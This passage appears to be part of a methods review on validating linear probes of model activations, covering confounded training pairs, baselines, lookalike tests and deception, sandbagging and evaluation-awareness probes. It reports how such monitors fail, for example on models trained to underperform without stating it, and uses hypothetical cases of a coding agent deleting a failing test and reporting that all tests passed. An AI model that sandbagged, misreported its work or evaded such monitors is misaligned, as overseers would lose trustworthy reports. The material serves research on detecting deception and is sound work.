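To measure how much wording affects a probe's direction, Noël wrapped identical task text in six wordings that present it as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use. Pairing them gave 36 directions for each model. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different pairs of wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37. A direction therefore depends heavily on the wording and would hardly change if more tasks were added.

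The choice of wording can also reverse a conclusion. When Noël kept the evaluation wording fixed and changed the ordinary-use wording, the correlation between model size and probe score across four Qwen 2.5 models moved from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models is a small sample, but correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families. Differences in prompts could therefore partly explain why Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek disagree about whether awareness grows with model size. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take about nine pairs of wordings, assuming the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

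Careful training pairs also can't make up for a confounded test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built a direction from 16 matched pairs and tested how well it separated real user requests from questions in the honesty benchmark MASK. In each of six models, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, though some layers were below chance. The paper acknowledges that the two sets of test prompts differ in topic, style and length, but argues that the matched pairs make the direction unlikely to follow such features. Noël's results weaken that argument, because a direction that mostly reflects the wording of its training pairs might separate the test prompts by style.

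### A procedure for choosing examples

A good first step is to list every property that differs between the positive and negative examples, including their source and the model that generated them. Features that affect the whole text, such as language and layout, deserve the most attention because they tend to change the activations the most.

The next step is to cross the properties that are easy to vary and match the others. Crossing can take very little work. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), a model had to label SAD prompts as "Testing" or "Deployment" by choosing A or B. The researchers swapped the two options for half of the prompts in each class, so the letter could not give away the label. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used matching. Its positive examples were sentences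 in which a model remarked that it was in a test, and its negatives were sentences of similar length and format from reasoning without such a remark.

Examples should be minimal pairs where the concept allows it, and should express the concept in many different ways. Both members of a pair should stay together in either the training or the test data, since the probe may otherwise do well on a test prompt because that prompt resembles one from training. The model organism study kept all sentences from the same prompt together for this reason.

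A probe should also be tested on whole sources that were left out of its training data. For Devbunova's design, this would require at least two independent collections for each of the four groups, so that a probe could be trained on one set of collections and tested on the other.

Finally, it can help to vary the negatives, choosing each kind to rule out a particular confound. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows how much. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in an email or file so that an AI agent reading it will do something its user didn't ask for. Researchers usually take their negatives from other moments of the same attacked conversations, so the position in the conversation helps to predict the label. Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of negative. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without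 the injection, and a lookalike is a harmless notice in the format of an attack. The table gives the share of each kind that a probe wrongly flagged, as a median across six open models.

| Negatives in the training data | Clean twins flagged | Lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Usual negatives | 57% | 96% |
| Usual negatives and clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Usual negatives and lookalikes | 37% | 12% |
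| All three | 16% | 9% |

Each addition mainly fixed the error it targeted. The position of the extra negatives in the conversation mattered more than their number. When the researchers added the same number of clean moments from other positions, the probe still flagged 45% of the clean twins.

They also held out whole applications, for example by training on banking and Slack and testing on travel and office work. A probe trained with both kinds of added negative still raised few false alarms in the held-out applications, flagging 6% of clean twins and 10% of lookalikes. But at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while a standard probe caught 95%. It had caught 96% of such attacks in familiar applications, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem.

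## Checking a fitted probe against baselines and its own false positives

Researchers can only balance the surface features they think of, so a fitted probe may still use one they missed. They can check for this by examining the probe's mistakes. If a "car" probe accepts empty streets, for example, something about streets must be raising its score. They can also compare the probe with a simpler method that could not have learned the concept.

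### Training a second probe on the first one's mistakes

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues turned a probe's mistakes into an experiment. They followed the same steps for each of their 148 kinds of object:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run the probe on more images without the object until it has wrongly accepted 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe, using those 50 false positives as the positive examples and the original 50 negatives as the negatives.
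4. Test both probes on the same held-out images, half of which show the object.

The second "car" probe has therefore learned from no pictures labeled as cars. On average, the second probes classified 74% of the held-out images correctly, compared with 81% for the standard probes. Guessing would give 50%, so the standard probes beat guessing by 31 points and the second probes beat it by 24. A researcher who saw only a score of 74% could not tell that the probe's training images had never shown the object.

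The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44, and those for "countertop" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.54. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues concluded that much of the standard probes' accuracy comes from features that predict the object without being necessary for it.

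The similarity is less striking than it looks, because both probes used the same negatives. Suppose the object images, the false positives and the negatives had nothing in common, so that their average activations a, b and c were perpendicular and equally long. The two difference-of-means directions would be a − c and b − c, and their product would be

(a − c)·(b − c) = |c|²

Each direction has a length of √2 × |c|, so the cosine between them would be 0.5 even though the two sets of positives shared no feature. Averages of only 50 images contain a lot of random variation of this kind. The probes in the experiment used logistic regression, so this calculation only roughly estimates the effect. Selecting false positives also raises the cosine, because these images had to score high on the first direction to be included.

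The accuracy result doesn't have this problem, but its meaning depends on what the false positives show. Those for "car" included roads and buildings, which are scenery, while those for "dog" seemed to share the features of living animals. A probe trained on cats and horses could recognize many dogs by their fur and legs, which are part of the dog rather than the background. The 74% therefore reflects both confounds and real parts of the concept. Someone has to look at the images to tell them apart, because accepting a bus as a car is a different mistake from accepting an empty road.

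Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried removing the shared part from the standard direction. If v and f are the standard and second directions, both of length 1, the corrected direction is

v − (f·v)f

With a cosine of 0.62, this subtraction removes 0.62², or 38%, of the direction's squared length. Images generated to match the "car" direction as closely as possible showed much less road and vegetation after the correction. But if the false positives had included buses, the same subtraction would have removed some of the response to wheels. Retraining the probe with its false positives as extra negatives may work better, because the new probe can keep whatever helps tell cars from buses.

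### Comparing the probe with one for a suspected feature

A researcher who suspects that a probe has picked up a particular surface feature can fit a second probe to that feature and measure the cosine between the two directions. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried this on small language models while training them to classify film reviews. In one version, nearly all the negative training reviews were in capitals and the positive ones in lower case. In another, the reviews began with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" depending on their sentiment. After training, the sentiment direction in Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.28 with the direction for capitals, but only 0.007 with the direction for speaker labels.

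A low cosine between a surface feature's direction and the concept's is only weak evidence that the feature does little harm. Singh concluded that the harm is limited if the two directions stay separate, even when a probe can easily detect the feature. But the speaker labels did cause harm, since Llama's accuracy in a smaller set of training runs was 30 points lower on reviews without them. Changing the feature and checking whether the score moves is a more direct test.

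### Tracing where the score comes from

With images, researchers can also check which part of a picture raises the score. Because a linear score is a sum, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could split it into one contribution for each of the 49 positions in the layer's 7 × 7 grid:

contribution of a position = b/49 + sum of w × z over the 2,048 activations there

The contributions add up exactly to the score and can be laid over the picture as a map. These maps revealed that the "building" probe used the upper corners, which was hard to see in the other visual checks.

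A more common check is to look at the pictures with the highest scores. For "car", these were wide street scenes with roads and buildings. But the ranking included only pictures that contained a car, so an empty road could not have appeared at the top. Maps are also limited, because the activations at one position in a late layer depend on much of the picture. A contribution that appears on the car may therefore partly reflect the road around it.

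The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions in these maps that falls inside the object's outline. Standard probes averaged 0.16. Whether this is low depends on the size of the object. If an object covers 10% of a picture, contributions spread evenly over the picture would score 0.10.

They also measured how much the score moves when an edit leaves the object in place, such as mirroring the picture or replacing its background. If Δz is the resulting change in activations and w has length 1, the measure is

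robustness = 1 − average of |w·Δz| / |Δz|

Standard probes had robustness scores of 0.94 for new backgrounds and about 0.98 to 0.99 for mirroring, added noise and removing colour. A random direction in a space with 100,000 dimensions would score even higher, about 0.997, while detecting nothing, because it is almost perpendicular to any given change. Robustness can help in choosing between equally accurate probes, but a high score alone is no evidence that a probe has learned the concept.

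### Which fitting methods did better

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used these measures to compare several ways of fitting a probe. One trains the probe to match the object's outline, so that its score comes from the right part of the picture. Another uses one weight for each kind of activation across all 49 positions, which reduces the number of weights from about 100,000 to 2,048. The table shows averages for some of these methods.

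| Fitting method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Logistic regression, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Outlines, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Average of the last two directions | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

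Using the same weights at every position in the image improved logistic regression on all three measures. Whether something is a car doesn't depend on where it is in the picture, so this restriction removes some accidental patterns without removing anything the probe needs. The difference of means did worst with random backgrounds, and more training images did not help it, since a few unusual pictures hardly change an average. Probes trained on outlines did best with random backgrounds but worst on ordinary images. Their high segmentation scores are not independent evidence, because they were trained to match outlines.

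None of the methods scored far above the 50% expected from guessing once the background was random. Some of that drop may come from the artificial look of the edited pictures. Most of the better methods in the table can't be used on language models, because deception can't be outlined in a text the way an object can in a picture. Researchers who probe language models rely more on comparisons with baselines.

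### Random labels

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify each input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and using it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labeled a preposition. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

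Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task's random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could learn almost any labeling of the words.

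*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* criticizes control tasks because a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training data can solve them without learning any parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with one that had random weights. Selectivity therefore depends on both how flexible the probe is and how easily it can identify words from the activations.

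The bigger limitation for concept probes is that comparing real labels with random ones doesn't rule out confounds, because random labels are unrelated to both the concept and the confound. A probe that detects roads would do well on real car labels and badly on random ones, just as a true car detector would. It would therefore have high selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

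In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified with 63.6% accuracy which of ten emotions a description expressed. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But a classifier that used only the words of the description reached 54.6%, so beating the shuffled-label baseline doesn't show that the probe captured more than wording.

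Random labels are more useful as a control if they preserve a suspected confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied activations from a model's written reasoning into runs where it had to answer directly, and trained probes to predict which copies would succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do fairly well by reading only the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between the activations and the labels. All 50 probes in the main results beat control probes trained on the shuffled labels, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. Position alone therefore can't explain their performance, although another confound could.

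### Random directions

Another baseline replaces the fitted direction with a random one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* ran this comparison on the direction from its 16 matched pairs and reports that it confirmed the direction's success was specific to evaluation awareness. That conclusion is too strong, because a direction that tracked the style of the test prompts would beat a random one just as easily. The comparison shows that the fitted direction carries some information about the label, but not what that information is.

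The researchers also checked whether the probe's score predicted how clearly a model's output mentioned being tested, as rated by another model. They computed the correlation at every layer and reported the highest for each model, which was 0.188 in Qwen3-32B. The highest of many correlations can look meaningful by chance, so they repeated the procedure with random directions as a baseline. The random directions reached only 0.134 in Qwen3-32B, but they produced a higher peak than the probe in four of the six models.

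### The text alone

A stricter baseline for language models is a classifier trained on the text alone, without the activations. It is usually a logistic regression on counts of words and short phrases, with rare ones given more weight. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats both this classifier and always guessing the most common label.

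Some probes do better than baselines based on word statistics. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment with a method based on activations, compared with 0.83 for word counts. It attributes the gap to phrases such as "not bad", which are positive although the words look negative. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that its probe did significantly better than word statistics when both were trained on generated conversations and tested on other datasets.

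Comparing a probe with a text classifier is fair only if the classifier gets as many labeled examples as the probe. For toxic language, the word-count classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* had an AUROC of 0.84 with 500 labeled examples and 0.90 with about 5,000. A researcher who trained the classifier on fewer examples than the probe would overstate what the activations add.

A probe that beats a word-count baseline in a fair comparison may still be using a confound, such as a difference in tone or subject that word counts miss but a language model picks up easily. A tie with the baseline doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. If the words in the examples give away the label, a probe that uses the concept and one that uses the words will both do well, so we can't tell them apart from those examples.

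### Floors and ceilings

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines the text baseline with an upper limit. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs makes possible, and the ceiling is the score that all the information available to the model makes possible. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

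For example, the emotion probe scored 63.6%, which is 9.0 points above its text floor of 54.6%. If the ceiling were perfect accuracy, the probe would have covered about 20% of the 45.4-point gap between floor and ceiling.

Garg applied this to several well-known claims about what models represent. One is that Llama-2 represents the locations of named places. Another concerns a model trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. The floor for Othello is based on who placed each disc, without computing any flips. Scores for locations are the share of variation the probe explains, and scores for the board are accuracies. The ceiling is 1 in every row.

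| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of places worldwide (Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Locations of places in New York City (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The spelling of a place name reveals a surprising amount about where the place is, but the worldwide probe predicts location much better than spelling alone does. The New York probe doesn't, perhaps because many of the names contain a borough or a street number. For Othello, the result depends on how the researcher labels the discs. A linear probe for whether each disc is black or white does worse than a record of who placed each disc. But a probe for which discs belong to the current player recovers nearly all the information that flips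 add to that record.

Probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status were 94% to 98% accurate, but classifiers using word counts from the conversations did about as well, at 92% to 98%. AI models had played the users in these conversations, each with a given attribute that they were supposed to reveal. Garg therefore takes the result to mean that the data can't show whether the chatbot has an internal representation of its user.

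Truth probes did better. On most of the datasets that Garg took from Marks and Tegmark, wording alone predicted the answer about as well as guessing. The exceptions were comparisons of numbers, where wording predicted the answer with 97% to 99% accuracy. High scores for a probe trained and tested on those comparisons are therefore weak evidence that it learned truth rather than wording.

The ceiling matters most when a probe is used on new data, where a lower score can mean that the cases are harder for any method, not that the probe has stopped tracking the concept. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies and probed them for a measure of the studies' total precision. On a new kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the measure. The share of headroom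 recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score doesn't show that the networks represented the measure less well.

Garg could calculate that ceiling exactly because the data came from a known formula. Truth and deception have no such formula, so the ceiling is usually set at a perfect score, which can make the probe look worse than it is. A better text classifier might raise the floor, so a weak one makes the probe look better. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several baselines when none is clearly right.

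### Removing the words that state the behaviour

Researchers can also delete the words that reveal a behavior and test the probe again. A model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, may have a system prompt that tells it to do so, or may write in its reasoning that it will give a wrong answer. A probe that reads activations from those words could succeed just by detecting that text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out such text lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

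The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. The table compares the probes' AUROC on these models with their AUROC in the ordinary evaluations, where the textual evidence was present.

| Behaviour | Ordinary evaluation | Models trained not to state it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

For sandbagging, the probe was hardly better than guessing. This matters for safety because a monitor that reads activations is most useful when the text doesn't reveal the behaviour. But the two columns differ in their models as well as their text. The models in the second column were specially trained, which may have changed how they represent the behaviour. The training may also have taught them to underperform without any representation of underperforming for a probe to find. The filtering results are clearer evidence that the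 probes depend on explicit statements, because filtering doesn't require a new model.

Deleting words can have side effects too. *The Illusion of Intent* removed highly predictive words from the prompts used to test probes for malicious intent, and the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes rely on keywords, and the probes clearly do depend on them heavily. However, a probe that had only lost its one clue would score about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means the probe ranks harmless prompts above malicious ones more than nine times out of ten, so the deletion must have left or created a difference that pushes the scores in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent, which avoids this problem because nothing has to be deleted.

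## Testing atypical members and lookalikes

Penguins and bats can help show whether a "bird" probe measures membership or typicality. Penguins are atypical members because they can't fly, and bats are lookalikes because they are mammals that fly. A probe that measures membership should score penguins above bats, while one that measures typicality may score bats higher. Robins are less informative because they are birds and also look like birds, so either kind of probe should score them highly.

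### How closely scores follow human ratings

The first comparisons of directions with human ratings used word embeddings. In *Semantic Projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) used GloVe, which represents each word as a list of 300 numbers. To get a direction for size, they subtracted each of "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of "large", "big" and "huge", then averaged the nine differences. The result is a difference of means with three examples on each side. They projected animal names onto this direction and compared the results with ratings from 25 people, who placed each animal on a scale from small to large.

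They did the same for 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by danger. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.47, with a range from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the raters, and allowing for it raises the median to 0.61. The method needed the contrast between the two ends of the scale. When they projected onto the "large" words alone, the median fell to 0.18, and with the "small" words alone it was 0. Words for opposite sizes presumably have a lot in common, and subtracting one set from the other removes it.

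Representations from a modern language model do much better. Xu and colleagues used the same 52 combinations to test the representations that LLaMA3-70B inferred from descriptions, and found a median rank correlation of 0.82. But size and danger come in degrees, so a direction for either should give graded scores. Neither study tested how typical a member is of its category.

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*. They showed people photographs of three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. From about 1.45 million answers, they computed 49 numbers for each of 1,854 objects. They then scored each object by its dot product with the average of its category, much as a prototype model would, and compared the scores with people's typicality ratings. The median correlation across nine categories was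 0.55. It was 0.69 for weapons but −0.14 for animals, and the results for animals, tools, body parts and furniture were not statistically significant. Because the numbers came from human choices, the result mainly reflects people's sense of similarity. However, two embeddings derived from text did about as well, at 0.52 and 0.56.

Language models seem to follow typicality less closely. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items from the experiments of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg. They grouped the items by the similarity of the models' representations, and the groups matched human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 at the best layers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They measured typicality by the cosine between the representations of an item's name and its category's name, such as "robin" and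 "bird". In the models' input embeddings, this cosine correlated with human typicality ratings at 0.38 for BERT, an older model, and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The correlation was even weaker in the layers that best separated the categories.

A network can therefore separate categories without ranking their members as people do. But the cosine between two words is not a probe's score, and it may miss what a model has learned about typicality. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, measured the probability that various models assigned to "bird" after "A robin is a". These probabilities had correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 with people's typicality ratings. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, cite a later study in which ChatGPT rated typicality directly, and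 its ratings had correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 with people's.

There are few newer tests on activations. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated the typicality test with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They measured similarity by the share of active features two words had in common. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, the correlation between this similarity and human typicality ratings was close to zero for most categories. None of these studies fitted a probe to labeled birds and non-birds and compared its scores with typicality ratings, so they don't show how far a concept probe measures typicality.

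### A test set in four parts

Researchers can instead test a probe directly on atypical members of the concept and on nonmembers that resemble typical members. This test requires four groups of cases. The examples below use the concept "deceptive reply" and count a reply as deceptive if the model says something it believes is false in order to mislead the user.

| Group | Bird | Deceptive reply |
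|---|---|---|
| Typical members | Robin | A model that deleted a user's file invents a long story about a hacker |
| Atypical members | Penguin | A coding agent that removed a failing test reports in one neutral line that every test passed |
| Lookalikes | Bat | A model helping an actor rehearse recites a liar's excuse |
| Plain non-members | Chair | A model gives a recipe for soup |

The labels have to come from a written definition, because typicality ratings can't supply them. The data that Shani and colleagues took from Rosch include the bat as an atypical bird, so a researcher who built a test set from them would mark a probe wrong for correctly rejecting bats.

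A single accuracy figure can hide failure on atypical members and lookalikes, as with the museum cars and empty roads. Suppose two probes classify a test set of 4,000 cases as follows.

| Group | Cases | Correct, probe 1 | Correct, probe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical birds | 1,900 | 1,900 (100%) | 1,805 (95%) |
| Atypical birds | 100 | 0 (0%) | 95 (95%) |
| Lookalikes | 100 | 0 (0%) | 95 (95%) |
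| Plain non-birds | 1,900 | 1,900 (100%) | 1,805 (95%) |
| All | 4,000 | 3,800 (95%) | 3,800 (95%) |

Both probes are 95% accurate overall, but probe 1 is wrong about every case in which appearance and membership disagree, while probe 2 has a 5% error rate in every group. Reporting accuracy separately for typical members, atypical members, lookalikes, and other nonmembers shows this difference.

The test also needs enough atypical members and lookalikes. If a probe makes no errors on n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is about 3/n. A probe with no false alarms on 20 lookalikes could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 14%, compared with about 1% if it had none on 300.

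### Which errors count against a probe

Suppose two other probes give these scores, and each classifies anything above zero as a bird.

| Case | Bird? | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Penguin | yes | 1 | −1 |
| Bat | no | −1 | 1 |
| Chair | no | −3 | −3 |

Both probes score the robin above the penguin, which matches human typicality ratings for birds, yet probe A classifies every case correctly. A lower score for penguins could mean that the network has weaker evidence that a penguin is a bird. As with people's ratings of odd numbers, scores that follow typicality don't prove that the concept is missing.

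Errors on only one of the middle groups aren't proof either. If a probe rejects both penguins and bats, its threshold may be too high, and if it accepts both, its threshold may be too low. Probe B makes both kinds of error, and no threshold can correct both because it scores the bat higher than the penguin.

A simple check for this is the AUROC on only atypical members and lookalikes, which is 1 for probe A and 0 for probe B. A result near 0.5 is ambiguous, because the probe might be weak or might give equal weight to the concept and a surface feature. A result well below 0.5 is much stronger evidence that the probe detects surface resemblance, since random errors wouldn't consistently score lookalikes above members.

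Including several kinds of lookalike also helps show which surface feature a probe responds to. A bird probe that accepts bats and butterflies but rejects wooden duck decoys is probably responding to flight, while one that accepts the decoys and rejects the butterflies is more likely responding to a bird's shape.

### Honest texts that look deceptive

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two published deception probes on lookalikes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained both on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one using examples from instructions to be honest or deceptive about simple facts, and the other using examples from role-play in which a character had a reason to lie.

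Gupta and colleagues adapted the same kinds of prompt so that the model's answers were not meant to deceive anyone. For instance, in a game of "wrong answers only", the model said that the Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines. In the recital test, it played an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse that his grandmother had needed surgery. They labeled all of these texts honest, so any text that a probe flagged as deceptive counted as a false positive.

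| Honest text | The model's task | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Complete a fact with an ironic falsehood | 87% to 100% |
| Wrong answers only | Complete a fact wrongly, as a game | 87% to 100% |
| Recital | Repeat a liar's line as an actor | 87% to 100% |
| Medieval peasant | Complete a fact as a 14th-century farmer | 4% (instructed-lie probe), 96% (role-play probe) |
| Alien | Complete a fact as a visitor from another planet | below 36% |
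| Paraphrase | Reword a deceptive reply from a story | below 36% |
| Translation | Translate a deceptive reply into Spanish | below 36% |

The probes also had false-positive rates between 87% and 100% on a set of counterfactual texts. Gupta and colleagues concluded that these probes don't detect an intention to deceive. They suggested that the probes respond to role-play, false information or text about deception.

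None of these features alone explains all the results. The alien and the peasant are both role-play, but the role-play probe flagged the peasant far more often, perhaps because of what the characters said. In the published samples, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, while the peasant claims that the human eye can see evil spirits. The instructed-lie probe flagged nearly all the wrong answers in the game but hardly any of the peasant's, so falsehood alone doesn't explain its results. It may respond to deliberately wrong answers, whereas the peasant, as a character, believes what he says.

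If so, whether some of these results count as failures depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Sarcasm and wrong answers are lookalikes if the target is intended deception, but they could count as members if it is any sentence the model knows is false. Smith and colleagues also note that one could argue fiction isn't false. The recital is a clearer failure under either definition, because the actor asserts nothing in his own voice.

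The probe may respond to the excuse just as strongly in paraphrases and translations as in recitations, despite the low rates for the first two. Gupta and colleagues averaged each probe's score over every token of the reply. In their samples, the recited excuse stands alone, but the paraphrase and the translation come with remarks about the task, which could lower the average. If the tokens of the excuse averaged 3 and an equal number of tokens in the remarks averaged −3, the whole reply would score 0.

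A badly placed threshold could also contribute to the false positives, but it can't fully explain them. If the instructed-lie probe's threshold were low enough to flag almost anything, the probe would have flagged more than 4% of the peasant texts. The stress tests contain only honest texts, so they cover just one of the two middle groups and can't be used to check whether the probes score harmless recitals above real deception that lacks the usual signs. Gupta and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other probes, training data or models.

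*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports similar errors. Its baseline deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful reply in a scenario about Boeing, though a probe trained on overt lies classified that reply correctly. The paper suggests that the baseline probe may flag truthful replies when the model's role, such as company spokesperson, calls for a lie. This hypothesis rests only on individual examples, but a researcher could test it by comparing the probe's scores on honest replies from spokespeople and from characters with no reason to lie.

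### Changing only the hidden fact

Bats differ from birds in many ways, as sarcasm does from lies, so a probe could reject either lookalike for the wrong reason. The theory view suggests a stricter test. If a hidden fact makes an animal a skunk, as the children in Keil's study seemed to assume, a researcher can change only that fact and keep the animal's appearance the same.

The network must have access to that fact. A photograph of a duck and a photograph of a perfect decoy may contain the same information. No probe could then do better than an AUROC of 0.5, and failing the test would say nothing about the probe. With a language model, the researcher can state the fact in the text:

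- Its parents were robins, but it grew up among bats. It has leathery wings and hunts at night.
- Its parents were bats, but it grew up among robins. It has leathery wings and hunts at night.

Both versions contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that counts words can't tell them apart. The researcher scores only the second sentence, which is identical in both, so any difference in score must come from information the model carried forward from the first sentence. The researcher should reverse the order of parents and upbringing in half of the pairs, since a probe might otherwise respond to whichever animal the text mentioned last.

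The researcher can then write the same pair for an animal with feathers and a red breast. Suppose that the four average scores are:

| | Looks like a robin | Looks like a bat |
|---|---|---|
| Parents were robins | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Parents were bats | 0.8 | −1.9 |

The effect of parentage is the top row's average minus the bottom row's, or 0.75 − (−0.55) = 1.3. The effect of appearance is the left column's average minus the right column's, or 1.4 − (−1.2) = 2.6. This probe passes the hidden-fact test because the real bird scores higher than the bat whenever the two look alike. But appearance has twice the effect of parentage, so the bird that looks like a bat scores below the bat that looks like a robin. A probe can therefore be sensitive to the fact that determines membership and still misclassify the difficult cases.

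A similar test works for false replies. Suppose a coding agent tells the user "Test 1 passed." In one version, the log above this reply records that test 1 passed and test 2 failed. In the other, the results are swapped. The reply is identical and the logs contain the same words, but the reply is false only in the second version. Hollinsworth and colleagues call such cases contextual falsehoods, because the conversation contains the evidence.

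A probe that separates the two versions might only detect that the reply contradicts an earlier part of the text. To check this, the researcher could add honest replies that correct a user's mistake. If the user says that test 1 failed and the log shows that it passed, the reply "Test 1 passed" contradicts the user but is true, so the probe should not flag it.

Even when the reply is fixed, the rest of the prompt can reveal the label. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trained lie probes on 306 pairs of prompts in which the user told the model to be either deceptive or honest. The model's reply was the same in both prompts of a pair, so the probe couldn't learn to recognize the wording of a lie, but it could still learn to recognize the instruction to deceive.

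Sometimes an example's correct label depends on what the model believes, which the text alone doesn't show. For example, the same denial of a hidden goal can be a lie from one model and honest from another. Researchers then need separate evidence of the belief. For one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions without pressure and kept only those it answered with the same letter all ten times. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* samples five answers from a model in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant and counts a later role-played answer as a lie if it contradicts them.

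Even then, other properties can go with belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. The risk is greatest for lookalikes of true statements, meaning plausible falsehoods such as claims that people of an earlier era believed. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* discards every question that the model gets wrong, so in its data whatever the model believes is also true. A probe for belief and a probe for truth would give the same answers on the remaining questions. To tell them apart, a researcher would need questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

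## Testing whether a truth probe carries over to other kinds of truth

Nobody can label examples of every kind of statement, so a truth probe is most useful if it also works on kinds that weren't in its training data. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether language models have a single truth direction that would make this possible. Much of the early dispute was about statements containing the word "not".

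### The problem of negation

Burns and colleagues found their truth direction with a method called contrast-consistent search. They answered each yes-or-no question both ways, which gave two opposite statements, and trained a probe to assign each one a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p and q, training minimizes

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. The probe therefore learns to rate one statement as true and the other as false, without any labels. Across ten datasets and five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions into the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall.

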